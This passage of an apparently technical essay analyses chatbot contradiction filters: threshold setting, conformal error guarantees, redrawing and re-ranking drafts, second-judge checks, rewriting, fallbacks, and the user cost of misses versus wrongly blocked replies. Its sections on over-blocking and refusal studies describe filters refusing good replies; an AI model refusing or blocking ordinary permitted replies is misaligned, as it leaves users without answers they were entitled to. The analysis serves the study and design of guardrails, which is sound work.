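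A bank's chatbot could also vary its threshold with the stakes of each reply. If a contradiction about a fee is 20 times as bad as a blocked reply, the filter should block when the probability of a contradiction reaches about 5%. For small talk, where the two errors may be equally bad, it should block at 50%. A crude rule could, for instance, treat any reply containing an amount, a date or a dose as high-stakes. But a correction to a wrong fee also contains an amount, so the lower threshold would block more honest corrections where they matter most.

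Another option is to set two thresholds and run a second check on prompts that score between them. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the researchers first blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more for harmfulness. With this single threshold, 10.8% of harmless prompts were refused, including the few that the chatbot itself refused, and the chatbot answered 2.4% of harmful ones. They then blocked prompts only if they scored 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3, and had Jev check the chatbot's answers to the rest. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 4.0%, but the share of harmful prompts answered rose to 5.6%. Only 8.1% of prompts needed the second check.

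Much of the two-threshold design's improvement in false positives came from being more lenient. When the Jev researchers retuned the single threshold and compared the two designs at equal rates of wrongful refusal, the two-threshold design was only modestly better, and not consistently so on data not used for tuning. The second check was also unreliable, since six of the 13 answers it blocked were safe.

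A slower, more accurate detector could check the drafts that the first detector scores in the middle range. Even an expensive LLM judge would be practical here, because it would run on only a fraction of the drafts. But it would never check contradictions that the first detector scores very low.

### Thresholds with an error guarantee

An operator may want to set a limit on an error rate in advance rather than decide how much each error matters. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They differ in which error they limit.

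Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, limit the false positive rate. For a contradiction gate, their method would work as follows:

1. Collect *n* replies that people have confirmed to be consistent, and score them with the detector.
2. Score the new draft, and count how many of the *n* replies score at least as high. Call this number *k*.
3. Flag the draft if (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no greater than the chosen limit.

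With 199 consistent replies and a 5% limit on false positives, the gate flags a draft only if nine or fewer of those replies score at least as high. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, and it doesn't require labelled contradictions, which are harder to collect. It does require the labelled replies and the live ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order.

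Bista and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on phishing and spam emails, with a 1% limit on the false positive rate. With a threshold set in the usual way, on a validation set, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the false positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall dropped from 88.7% to 56.4%.

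GPT-4o lost so much recall because it gave only ten different scores across the whole collection. A threshold can only separate one score from the next, and moving it by one score took the false positive rate from slightly over the limit to far below it. Averaging three runs of the model produced finer scores and raised recall to 73.2% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Both models are now old, but it is still worth checking how many different values a language model returns when asked for a score between 0 and 1.

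The guarantee depends on the live data resembling the labelled data. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a fine-tuned BERT model on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, it wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails, twice the limit. This problem is likely to be worse for a chatbot. Replies from one conversation resemble each other, so it would be better to sample one reply from each of many conversations. Updating the generator also changes the replies, even if the detector stays the same. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples and collecting a fresh set after every change to the scoring model.

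Limiting false positives doesn't guarantee high recall. Under the normal model, DECODE would catch about 48% of contradictions if its false positive rate were capped at 5%.

An operator who cares more about misses can limit those instead. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, do this for LLM judges that answer only "block" or "allow". These judges produce no score to put a threshold on, so the researchers write many versions of the judge's instructions and keep those whose miss rate is below the limit with high confidence. They then choose the version that blocks the fewest harmless requests. In tests on attacks against language models, the chosen instructions kept misses within the limit on new data.

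For a contradiction gate, this guarantee requires many labelled contradictions. To be 95% confident that a judge misses at most 10% of contradictions, an operator needs to test it on at least 29, and with only 29 the judge has to catch them all. Comparing ten versions of the instructions makes it more likely that one passes by luck, and the correction that Jawad and colleagues use raises the minimum to 51. If 1% of replies are contradictions, finding 51 means reading about 5,100 replies. A judge with a true miss rate of 13%, the rate GPT-5 had in the *VISTA* test, can pass only by chance.

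The quantity that users notice is the residual rate, and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a guarantee of nearly that kind. It releases an output only if its reliability score is high enough, and sets the cut-off so that the expected error among released outputs stays below a limit. The standard version adds a safety margin to the error rate measured on *n* released examples:

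√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 5% and 1,000 labelled replies, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, more than the 3% residual rate that DECODE's gate would have left. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,000 labelled replies. This bound is loose for rare errors, and the method that Jawad and colleagues use to bound the missed rate would need far fewer. A chatbot that contradicts itself in 1% of replies already meets a 1% limit without a gate, so the operator would be labelling replies mainly to prove that it does.

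These guarantees can also apply separately to different kinds of reply. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) checks the individual fields of commands that a language model sends to other software, and gives each type of field its own error limit and threshold. A chatbot operator could set a tight limit for replies about fees and a loose one for small talk, or separate limits for early and late replies. Each group then needs its own labelled examples. Under the paper's formula, a group with a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples, and with only 99 the gate can't make any errors on them. The paper pools field types that it can't certify individually.

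### Threshold settings in current products

Commercial guardrails mostly check for harmful content or for claims that a source document doesn't support, not for self-contradiction. But the operator of a contradiction filter would probably get similar settings.

Some products let users set the threshold. OpenAI advises developers to start its hallucination check at a confidence of 0.7, raise it to 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags, and lower it towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors. Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, scores several kinds of unsafe content from 0 to 1, with an adjustable default threshold of 0.5. AWS lets operators choose any value from 0 to 0.99 for its grounding check and suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational use. The AWS score measures how well a reply is supported, so raising the threshold makes the filter stricter, whereas raising it in the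 other two products makes the filter more lenient.

Other products offer a few named levels. Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* describes a confidence level that operators set separately for each filter. A filter set to "HIGH" flags content only at high confidence, while one set to "LOW_AND_ABOVE" flags content at any level of confidence.

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* uses severity levels, with medium as the default. Severity describes how bad the content is, so it corresponds to C_miss in the cost rule rather than to *p*, which describes how sure the system is. Microsoft describes the low setting as "Least restrictive", which can mislead because that setting flags everything of low severity and above, making it the strictest of the three.

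A numerical threshold may offer less control than it appears to. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4.1 has the same precision, 78.5%, at 80%, 90% and 95% recall. This is probably because the model gives only a few different confidence values, as GPT-4o did with the emails, so moving the threshold often changes nothing. Token probabilities could provide a finer score, but Jawad and colleagues point out that they aren't available through Anthropic's interface for Claude or from OpenAI's reasoning models.

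None of these settings lets an operator specify an error rate, such as wrongly blocking at most 2% of replies. A confidence threshold of 0.7 in one product has no fixed relation to 0.7 in another, and its meaning may change even within one product. AWS warns that the two versions of its grounding check can score the same reply differently, and tells customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching versions.

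## What the system does after the filter fires

When the filter blocks a draft, the user is still waiting for an answer. The argument for strict blocking depends on the system having something better to send, but Nie and colleagues suggest blocking without saying what to send instead. The system could generate a new draft, choose the best of several, check the flag with a second detector, rewrite the draft, raise the contradiction with the user, or send a fixed or neutral fallback message.

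The quality of the replacement depends on whether the filter was right to block the draft. After a false positive, the generator will probably write another consistent draft, so the user loses little. If the draft did contain a contradiction, the next one may repeat it if something in the conversation caused it.

### Drawing again

Suppose that every draft is an independent draw with the same base rate *b*, and that the detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*. A draft then passes the gate with probability

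*q* = *b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

where *b*(1 − *r*) is the chance that it is a contradiction the detector misses. The system needs a second draft with probability 1 − *q*, a third with probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. If it gives up after *n* drafts, the chance that it sends a contradiction is

*b*(1 − *r*) × (1 + (1 − *q*) + … + (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹) = *b*(1 − *r*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ) / *q*

and the chance that it sends any draft at all is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the residual rate:

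*b*(1 − *r*) / *q*

Allowing more drafts makes it more likely that one will pass the filter, but it doesn't change the chance that a passing draft is a contradiction. With DECODE's live error rates, a single draft passes 74% of the time. The chance that at least one draft passes rises to 93% with two drafts and 98% with three, while the share of passing drafts that are contradictions stays at 3%.

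Redrawing still helps a great deal with false positives. The DECODE gate would have blocked 899 good replies in the recorded conversations, but with redrawing, most of the affected users would have received another good reply after a short wait. The generator would have to write about 1.4 drafts per reply on average.

The assumption of one base rate for every turn is too kind to the method, though. Some questions invite contradictions and most don't. Take 1,000 turns, of which 900 are ordinary, with a 2% chance that a draft is a contradiction, and 100 are difficult, with a 67% chance. These invented numbers give the same overall base rate of 8.5%. With DECODE's error rates, the contradictions that reach users are:

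| | Ordinary turns | Difficult turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18 | 67 | 85 |
| One draft, nothing sent if blocked | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Redraw until a draft passes | 6 | 40 | 46 |

If the system sends nothing when the filter blocks a draft, about 735 replies go out and 22 of them (3%) are contradictions. If it redraws until a draft passes, 1,000 replies go out and 46 (4.6%) are contradictions. The rate rises because the filter blocks more than half of the drafts on difficult turns, and the new drafts for those turns are also likely to be contradictions. With redrawing, the filter prevents fewer than half of all contradictions, although the detector catches three quarters of contradictory drafts.

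### Choosing the best of several drafts

Re-ranking means generating several candidate replies and sending the one the detector scores as least contradictory. Nie and colleagues tried this with BlenderBot at 76 points in conversations where the bot had contradicted itself. Three people then judged each new reply.

The researchers generated candidate replies with beam search and top-k sampling. Beam search develops several likely wordings in parallel, and they kept ten. Top-k sampling picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random from the *k* most likely, so its replies vary more. The researchers set *k* to 40 and describe re-ranking 40 samples. They also tried sample-and-rank, which draws 20 replies and keeps the reply to which the generator assigned the highest probability, without using the detector.

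| Method | Flagged by the detector | Contradiction, at least two of three judges | Contradiction, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 69.7% | 84.2% | 42.1% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 46.1% | 55.3% | 29.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 42.1% | 69.7% | 44.7% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked | 2.6% | 39.5% | 13.2% |
| Sample-and-rank, no detector | 39.5% | 55.3% | 31.6% |

The row for ordinary top-k sampling shows that some turns are more likely than others to produce contradictions. People marked fewer than an eighth of the bots' lines as contradictions overall, but at these 76 points about 70% of fresh random drafts were contradictions.

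With top-k sampling, re-ranking removed about 43% of the contradictions that a majority of judges identified and about 70% of those that all three did. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.023, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Re-ranking helped beam search less because the ten candidates were often near copies of one another, so when the best one contradicted an earlier line, the others usually did too. An operator who redraws from a current model at a low temperature, which makes its output less random, should expect the same problem.

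After re-ranking with top-k sampling, the detector flagged only two of the 76 replies as contradictory, while at least two judges found contradictions in 30. Nie and colleagues warn that the detector's figure is too optimistic, because the same model chose the replies and then scored them. With 40 candidates to choose from, it can nearly always find one with a low score, but it also gives low scores to contradictions it can't recognise.

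These 76 contexts also allow a rough check of the derivation for repeated draws. Among the single top-k replies, the judges found 53 contradictions and the detector flagged 32 replies. Even if every flag was right, 21 of the 44 unflagged replies were contradictions, so filtering a single draw left a contradiction rate of at least 48%. Choosing among 40 draws left a slightly lower rate, 39.5%, but the samples are too small to distinguish the two rates.

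In theory, re-ranking should have done much better than this, because it picks the reply with the lowest score rather than the first one under the threshold. In the normal model used earlier to estimate DECODE's curve, the lowest-scoring of 40 replies would be a contradiction only about 6% of the time, even if 70% of the candidates were contradictions. The large difference suggests that the detector's misses are systematic. A pairwise detector's input doesn't include the user's question, so it may give every version of "Yes, two" a low score. Re-ranking then tends to select the contradictions that the detector misses.

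#### Re-ranking replies that were already fine

In the preprint, Nie and colleagues report a much smaller benefit from the same experiment. With top-k sampling, the share of replies that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Those figures cover 176 contexts, the same 76 plus another 100 in which BlenderBot had not contradicted itself. In the published paper, they explain that there was little to improve in the other 100.

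In the 100 contexts that were fine to begin with, re-ranking seems to have raised the share of judges' votes for "contradiction" from about 6% to about 15% with top-k sampling, and from about 10% to about 19% with beam search. The paper doesn't discuss this increase, which is calculated by subtracting the published results for the other 76 contexts from those for all 176. The calculation assumes that the 76 contexts had the same labels in both analyses, and 100 contexts is a small sample, but the increase appears with both methods.

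If the rise is real, it would be safer for an operator to keep the first draft unless the gate flags it. If 8.5% of turns are like the 76 and the rest are like the 100, re-ranking every reply with top-k sampling would increase contradiction votes from about 11% to about 17%. By the same subtraction, the detector flagged only 19 of the 100 ordinary top-k replies, so the gate would have kept the other 81 unchanged.

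Another possible improvement comes from Google's chatbot *LaMDA* (2022), which generated several candidates, removed those that a safety classifier rejected, grounded the replies in an external knowledge source and then ranked candidates by quality. A contradiction filter could similarly remove candidates that score above the threshold and use a separate measure to choose among the rest, so that the choice no longer favours the replies with the lowest contradiction scores. The sample-and-rank results mildly support this, because choosing by the generator's own probability gave fewer contradictions than a single top-k draw.

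#### Lists with no consistent candidate

A detector can't pick a good reply from a list that doesn't contain one. In *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They gave a chatbot a line it had supposedly said, such as "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", and then a yes-or-no question about it. The consistent answer was yes to some questions and no to others, such as "Aren't you in South Carolina?" A classifier then sorted the bot's answers into yes and no.

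When a question needed a denial, beam search with ten candidates produced only contradictions 8% to 25% of the time, depending on the model. In those cases, even a perfect filter would have left nothing to send. With 40 candidates, one of the models always produced at least one consistent answer, but only 58% of its answers to these questions were consistent.

With random sampling, 99.4% of lists from the largest BlenderBot tested had at least one consistent answer to a question that needed a denial, up from 76.8% with beam search. However, only 46% of the answers on the sampled lists were consistent, so the detector had to correctly reject more than half of them. If sampling works similarly in Nie and colleagues' contexts, which weren't limited to yes-or-no questions, most of the contradictions left after re-ranking were due to detector errors rather than a lack of consistent candidates.

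Sato and colleagues got the best lists from BlenderBot after unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to assign low probability to contradictory replies. In the strongest version, 94% of the lists for denials had a consistent answer, and 97% of the answers on those lists were consistent. The bots are old, but the result suggests that an operator who can train the generator may gain more from doing so than from adding more candidates.

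Re-ranking also penalizes honest corrections, even with a perfect detector. If the bank's chatbot has wrongly said that an account is free, the candidate replies that repeat the mistake will have the lowest contradiction scores, so re-ranking will favor them over a correction. Drawing a new reply also has this bias.

#### A re-ranked chatbot with real users

One of ABC-Eval's four chatbots was a BlenderBot re-ranked in this way. Finch and colleagues first ran a pilot in which ten students talked to six bots and rated each conversation from 1 to 5. The re-ranked BlenderBot had the highest average, 4.1, ahead of BlenderBot 2 at 3.8. Each average comes from only ten conversations, so a difference of 0.3 means little.

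In the main study, the re-ranked bot took part in 100 of the 400 conversations, each at least 30 turns long. Finch and colleagues found consistency problems in all four bots. Across the four, self-contradictions, contradictions of the user and needless repetition appeared in about 5% of replies.

The study shows that re-ranking is practical, because it admitted only bots that could respond in under ten seconds, and users apparently liked talking to the one that re-ranked its replies. It doesn't show that re-ranking made the bot more consistent, because it didn't include an ordinary BlenderBot for comparison. BlenderBot 2 can't fill that role, because it is a different model with an added long-term memory.

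### Checking the flag with a second detector

A fast detector can check every draft and pass the ones it flags to a slower, more accurate judge. The system blocks a draft only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the combined recall is the product of their recalls, and the combined false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates.

Take DECODE's live rates for the first check and, for the second, the 86.8% recall and 8% false positive rate of GPT-5 in *VISTA*. The combined recall is 0.743 × 0.868, or about 64%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.22 × 0.08, or about 1.8%. For 1,000 drafts at a base rate of 8.5%:

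| Rule for blocking | Contradictions caught | Good replies blocked | Precision | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE flags | 63 | 201 | 24% | 3.0% |
| The judge flags | 74 | 73 | 50% | 1.3% |
| Both flag | 55 | 16 | 77% | 3.2% |
| Either flags | 82 | 258 | 24% | 0.4% |

Adding the judge to DECODE avoids 185 wrongful blocks but lets through eight more contradictions. DECODE alone is better only if a missed contradiction does more than about 22 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Compared with running the judge on every draft, the two-stage check wrongly blocks 57 fewer good replies but misses 19 more contradictions, so the judge alone is better if a miss is more than three times as bad as a wrongful block. The two-stage check also uses much less computation, because the judge runs on only about 26% of the drafts.

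Blocking a draft when either detector flags it best fits the word "strict". This catches 97% of contradictions but also blocks 28% of good replies, which would be tolerable only if the system could replace them with other good replies without the user noticing.

Neither two-detector rule removes the base rate problem. If 1% of drafts are contradictions, only about 27% of the drafts that both detectors flag will be contradictions.

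The two detectors' errors probably aren't independent. Both may flag a consistent reply because it sounds like a rebuttal, or a disputed reply because it is borderline. If the judge wrongly confirmed 30% of DECODE's false positives instead of 8%, the pair would block about 60 good replies per 1,000 drafts and precision would fall to about 48%.

GPT-5's test results already allow for some of this dependence, because the test used replies that a DECODE detector had scored as unusually contradictory. But Sato and colleagues left out replies that only one reader thought contradictory, so the 8% doesn't cover these disputed drafts, which are likely to be common among the drafts that DECODE flags in live use.

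The second detector should use different information from the first, because two pairwise detectors trained on the same data would tend to fail on the same replies. A judge that reads the whole conversation, including the user's questions, can dismiss some of the flags DECODE raised by comparing two lines out of context. It can't recover the 22 contradictions that DECODE never flagged.

The main drawback of a second check is delay. The system can't show the draft while the judge is checking it, and if the judge confirms the flag, the generator has to start again. If the judge takes two seconds, for example, the average delay is only about half a second, but about a quarter of the replies arrive two seconds late. The system can avoid some of this delay by having the generator write an alternative draft while the judge works, but it then discards most of those drafts.

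### Rewriting the draft

The system can repair a flagged draft instead of discarding it, by telling a model which statements conflict and asking it to revise the draft. This uses information that an independent redraw ignores. DECODE's pairwise design already provides that information by listing the earlier lines that conflict with the draft.

*Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* tests this kind of repair. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,100 short dialogues in which one side contradicts itself, each with an explanation of the conflict, and added a similar number of consistent dialogues from existing collections. They trained models with seven or eight billion parameters to detect and explain the contradictions, then had the models edit the dialogues, with or without an explanation in the prompt.

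A detector flagged 49.34% of the test dialogues before editing. A trained LLaMA 2 model given an explanation achieved the best result, reducing the share to 3.85%. The same model left 5.13% flagged without the explanation, and 7.70% before training. Explanations also improved the results of the other three trained models by about two to three percentage points.

A detector, rather than people, counted the remaining contradictions. In the re-ranking experiment, the contradiction rate was 2.6% by that kind of count and 39.5% according to human judges. The problem may be smaller here because the detector didn't choose among the edits. But it was trained on contradictory examples written by ChatGPT and consistent ones from other sources, so it may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. Editing a dialogue would make that style less obvious even if the contradiction remained.

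One of the paper's two strategies edits both conflicting statements and sometimes the lines between them. A live system can change only the new draft, because the user has already read the earlier statement. The method is also resource-intensive to use in real dialogue, according to the paper.

If a bot has an invented life, a rewriter can change only the later statement to match the earlier one. The bot that called itself a stay-at-home mom could say that it has two kids without misleading anyone about anything important. For the bank's chatbot, the same instruction would turn "The account costs $10 a month" back into "The account is free." A rewriter for factual answers needs a way to check which statement is true, or it will repeat the bot's earlier errors.

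With that evidence, rewriting can keep the correct fee and acknowledge that the earlier answer was wrong, which redrawing rarely does. The filter must let such acknowledged corrections through, or it will block the rewritten draft as well.

When the flag is wrong, as most of DECODE's live flags were, rewriting may also change a good reply, because the model has just read an explanation of a contradiction that isn't there. The operator could let the rewriter return the draft unchanged, in effect making it a second judge. The experiment doesn't show how well this works, because it reports only the share of dialogues flagged after editing, not how much the editing harmed consistent ones.

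### Raising the conflict with the user

When people notice an apparent contradiction, they often ask about it. *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with CIDER, a dataset of 27,180 Chinese dialogues. For each dialogue, a writer added a line that conflicts with something the same speaker said earlier, explained the conflict, and wrote a question the other speaker could ask to clear it up. If somebody says they went to the supermarket yesterday and then that they have been at home for four days, the question might be, "So were you home yesterday or did you go to the supermarket?"

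Zhang and colleagues then had models write such questions from either the two conflicting lines alone or the whole dialogue. They checked 100 questions from each setting by hand.

| Model | Successful, two lines | Successful, whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on CIDER | 56 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| BART, also given the explanation | 91 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 76 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
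| GPT-4 (2023) | 92 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

BART, a much smaller model, improved greatly when it was given an explanation of the conflict, so identifying the conflict seems to be harder than writing the question. For example, when a speaker wanted coffee because they were sleepy and then suggested Chinese tea, BART mistakenly asked whether they were really sleepy. GPT-4 was good at writing the questions but weaker at finding the conflicts. When it judged whether the last line of a dialogue was inconsistent, about 31% of its flags were wrong, compared with about 11% for a RoBERTa detector trained on CIDER.

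These results concern how a bot responds to an inconsistent user. Zhang and colleagues assume that a chatbot's own inconsistent replies can be caught before anyone reads them. A bot that contradicts itself usually can't ask the user which statement is right, because the user doesn't know whether the bot has children or what the bank charges. Asking makes sense when the answer depends on the user. If a booking bot has confirmed Tuesday and its next draft gives the day as Thursday, it can ask, "Did you want to move the booking to Thursday?" The user can then confirm a change that the filter would otherwise treat as an error.

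In other cases the bot has to acknowledge the conflict and say which statement stands. This helps only if the statement it picks is right, and *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) gives some reason for caution. The paper studies how models correct misunderstandings over four turns of conversation, including when a user's objection is misleading, and found that every model it tested was unreliable in its own way. In one example, DeepSeek points out a problem with the user's question but gives a wrong answer anyway, and corrects it only after the user objects.

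Acknowledging conflicts also requires much better precision than redrawing, because users would see a needless apology but never see a needless redraw. If a bot had acknowledged every conflict that DECODE flagged in the recorded conversations, it would have apologised for a nonexistent contradiction about 1.2 times per conversation. With the two-stage check, this would happen in roughly one conversation in eleven, assuming independent errors.

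### Fallback replies

A fallback reply that makes no claims is the only option guaranteed not to contradict anything, but it doesn't answer the user. Xu and colleagues' safety layer for offensive language used this kind of reply. In ABC-Eval, a fallback that changes the subject counts as ignoring what the user just said, and using the same one twice counts as needless repetition, both of which are faults.

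If the DECODE gate sent a fallback after every block, users would get about 1.5 of them in a conversation with six bot replies. It is better to redraw a few times and send a fallback only if every draft fails. The limit on redraws then becomes another setting that trades contradictions against lost answers. These are the results for the earlier example with 900 ordinary and 100 difficult turns:

| Drafts allowed | Contradictions sent | Fallback replies sent |
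|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 264 |
| 2 | 33 | 80 |
| 3 | 39 | 30 |
| No limit | 46 | 0 |

Allowing a second draft avoids 184 fallbacks and adds 11 contradictions. A third avoids another 50 fallbacks and adds six more contradictions. The remaining fallbacks also occur more often on difficult turns, which account for about a fifth of fallbacks with one draft and about three fifths with three. When the filter has rejected several drafts, the generator probably handles that question poorly, and a fallback is more likely to be better than a draft that eventually passes.

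The filter can also repeatedly block replies because they correct an earlier mistake. A fallback that changes the subject would then leave the customer believing that the account is free. For factual questions, the fallback message should therefore send the user to a reliable source. The bank's bot could say, "Please check our current list of fees before you decide," or pass the conversation to an employee. The system can do either without determining which of its statements is true.

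## What missed contradictions and wrongly blocked replies cost

The argument for strict blocking depends on a contradiction doing much more harm than the loss of a good reply. For the DECODE gate, it has to do more than 3.2 times as much harm, or users are better off without the filter. Nie and colleagues offered no evidence about either harm, and no study seems to have measured both in the same conversations. But several studies have measured one of them, and together they provide considerable evidence about what the gate must send instead of a blocked reply.

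### One scale for both errors

Let a contradiction be worth 0 to the user and a good reply 1, and let *v* be the value of whatever the system sends when it blocks a draft. If the gate blocks a flagged draft, the user gets *v*. If it lets the draft through, the user gets 1 when the flag was wrong and 0 when it was right, which averages out to the share of flags that were wrong. Blocking is better when

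*v* > 1 − precision

DECODE's live precision was 24%, so the value of the replacement reply, *v*, must exceed 0.76 for blocking to do more good than harm. This is equivalent to the ratio of 3.2, because *v* / (1 − *v*) is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false positive. With GPT-5's error rates from the balanced test in *VISTA*, *v* would have to exceed about 0.5 for the bots of 2020 and 0.9 for a chatbot that contradicts itself in 1% of replies.

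A replacement can also be worth less than 0 if users would rather have read the contradiction. In that case, even a perfect detector wouldn't justify sending the replacement.

### What contradictions do to users' ratings

Students talked to ABC-Eval's four bots and rated the quality of each conversation from 1 to 5. Finch and colleagues tested how well the share of replies with each fault predicted the rating. Self-contradiction was substantially related to quality, but so were irrelevance, ignoring the user and lack of empathy. Mistakes about common knowledge were among the strongest predictors.

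Bad chatbots tend to have many faults at once, so a contradiction could predict low ratings without causing them. To check for overlap, Finch and colleagues put all the labels into one model and removed them one at a time. Self-contradiction, irrelevance and lack of empathy each contributed distinct information about quality. This makes it more likely that contradictions themselves bother people, though the evidence is still correlational.

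The regressions don't directly show how much one contradiction hurts. If *x* is the share of replies with a fault and *b* is the slope of the regression, the share of the variation in ratings that the fault explains is

R² = *b*² × Var(*x*) / Var(rating)

A common fault can explain much of the variation in ratings simply because its frequency varies a lot between conversations. About 10% to 20% of the bots' replies contained irrelevant material, and about 6% contained self-contradictions. Suppose the two faults occur at random in 15% and 6% of replies, and each conversation has 15 bot replies. The share of irrelevant replies then has a standard deviation about 1.5 times that of the share of contradictory replies. If the two faults explained the same share of the variation in ratings, one contradiction would lower the rating about 1.5 times as much as one irrelevant reply.

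That comparison matters because a fallback that changes the subject is an irrelevant reply. If a contradiction is 1.5 times as bad as an irrelevant reply, the fallback is worth 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, far below the 0.76 that the DECODE gate needs. For the fallback to reach 0.76, a contradiction would have to be about 4.2 times as bad, and self-contradiction would then explain nearly eight times as much of the variation in ratings as irrelevance. That fits poorly with a study that found both substantially related to quality. These are rough numbers from four old bots, but they are strong evidence against a gate that changes the subject whenever it fires.

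### Trust after a contradiction

Ratings of one conversation could miss a loss of trust that shows up later. The closest experiment is *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026). A chatbot called Drew made small talk with 120 people and told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew later corrected itself for a third of them. The others got the correction from an expert chatbot or a web page.

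All three corrections changed people's beliefs by about the same amount. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 when it came from the expert chatbot and 4.76 when it came from the web page. Drew was openly contradicting its own earlier claim, so the result is another reason to let honest corrections through. The experiment can't show how much an unacknowledged contradiction reduces trust, because Sen and Lee had no group in which Drew silently changed its claim and none in which it made no mistake.

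*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) offers a weaker hint that inconsistency lowers trust. Participants trusted a chatbot that opposed their views less than a balanced one (4.56 against 5.49), and some complained about its inconsistent stance. But they also found it rigid, and it disagreed with them, so inconsistency may explain little of the difference.

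People learn to discount an unreliable assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant of mixed helpfulness persuaded 77% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first round. By the fourth round, as participants got feedback, it persuaded only 54%. The study was about wrong answers, but a contradiction gives users some of the same feedback without an outside source, since at least one of the two statements must be false. If contradictions have a similar effect, the harm from a missed one includes every later reply that the user no longer believes.

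The best-known case of financial loss is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's web page said the discount didn't apply to completed travel. The airline refused to refund the difference, and a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The bot had contradicted the web page, not itself, so a contradiction filter would have let its answer through. Still, the case gives an idea of what one misleading customer service reply can cost a company.

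### What users lose when the gate is wrong

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of the effect of wrongly blocked replies, in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the US 18 questions each, with answers that seemed to come from a live AI system. Some answers were correct, some were false, and none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question" or something close to it, and sometimes gave a reason.

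People rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. The published differences imply averages of about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals without a reason averaged 1.2. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but still preferred them to refusals without a reason.

If a contradiction is about as unsatisfying as a false answer, a bare refusal is worth roughly −2.4 on the scale above, and even a perfect detector wouldn't justify sending one. This probably overstates the problem. A contradiction is easier to notice than a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, so it may annoy people more. The participants also had nothing at stake in the answers. Nahar and colleagues warn that dissatisfaction isn't a sufficient reason to relax a refusal policy, particularly in clinical or legal settings.

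The experiment happens to resemble a filter with 50% precision, because the groups that saw four refusals got two fewer correct answers and two fewer false ones than the group that saw none. The system refused 22% of the time, close to the 26% of drafts that the DECODE gate would have blocked. When the refusals came without reasons, average satisfaction per answer was about 2.9, down from 3.4. However, the groups' overall ratings of the system, which covered trust, competence and usefulness, did not differ significantly. Sessions lasted only about a quarter of an hour, so this result may not hold for longer use.

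Nahar and colleagues found no sign that unexplained refusals become more irritating with repetition. Satisfaction with them was 1.23 when there were two refusals and 1.24 when there were four. Giving a reason helped less when refusals were more frequent. It raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 with two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 with four, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. An operator who explains the DECODE gate's blocks would be explaining about one reply in four, a higher rate than the one at which reasons stopped clearly helping.

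The wording of the reply that replaces a blocked one also matters. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, which found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that inform or redirect the user. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged an AI's responses to requests with a harmless or a harmful purpose. A deliberately vague answer, with general information and no mention that anything was missing, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, though people still preferred a full answer.

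These studies tested refusals of requests, not replies to small talk. The penalty could be larger in ordinary chat, because "I can't answer that" would be a stranger reply to "How was your weekend?" than to a question about explosives.

#### Delay

When the system redraws a blocked reply, the main harm from a false positive is the delay. In the earlier example with 900 ordinary and 100 difficult turns, redrawing delays 264 replies and prevents 39 contradictions, so the gate is worth having if a contradiction is more than about seven times as bad as a delay. For a delay of a second or two, that seems very likely for a factual bot and at least plausible for a social one.

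None of these studies measured how much users mind the wait. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a harm filter that uses the generator's internal signals instead of running a separate model. In the team's tests, the filter lengthened the wait for the first word by at most 3.56%. A contradiction filter would add more delay whenever it blocked a reply, because the chatbot would have to generate a second one.

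### Drift towards vague replies

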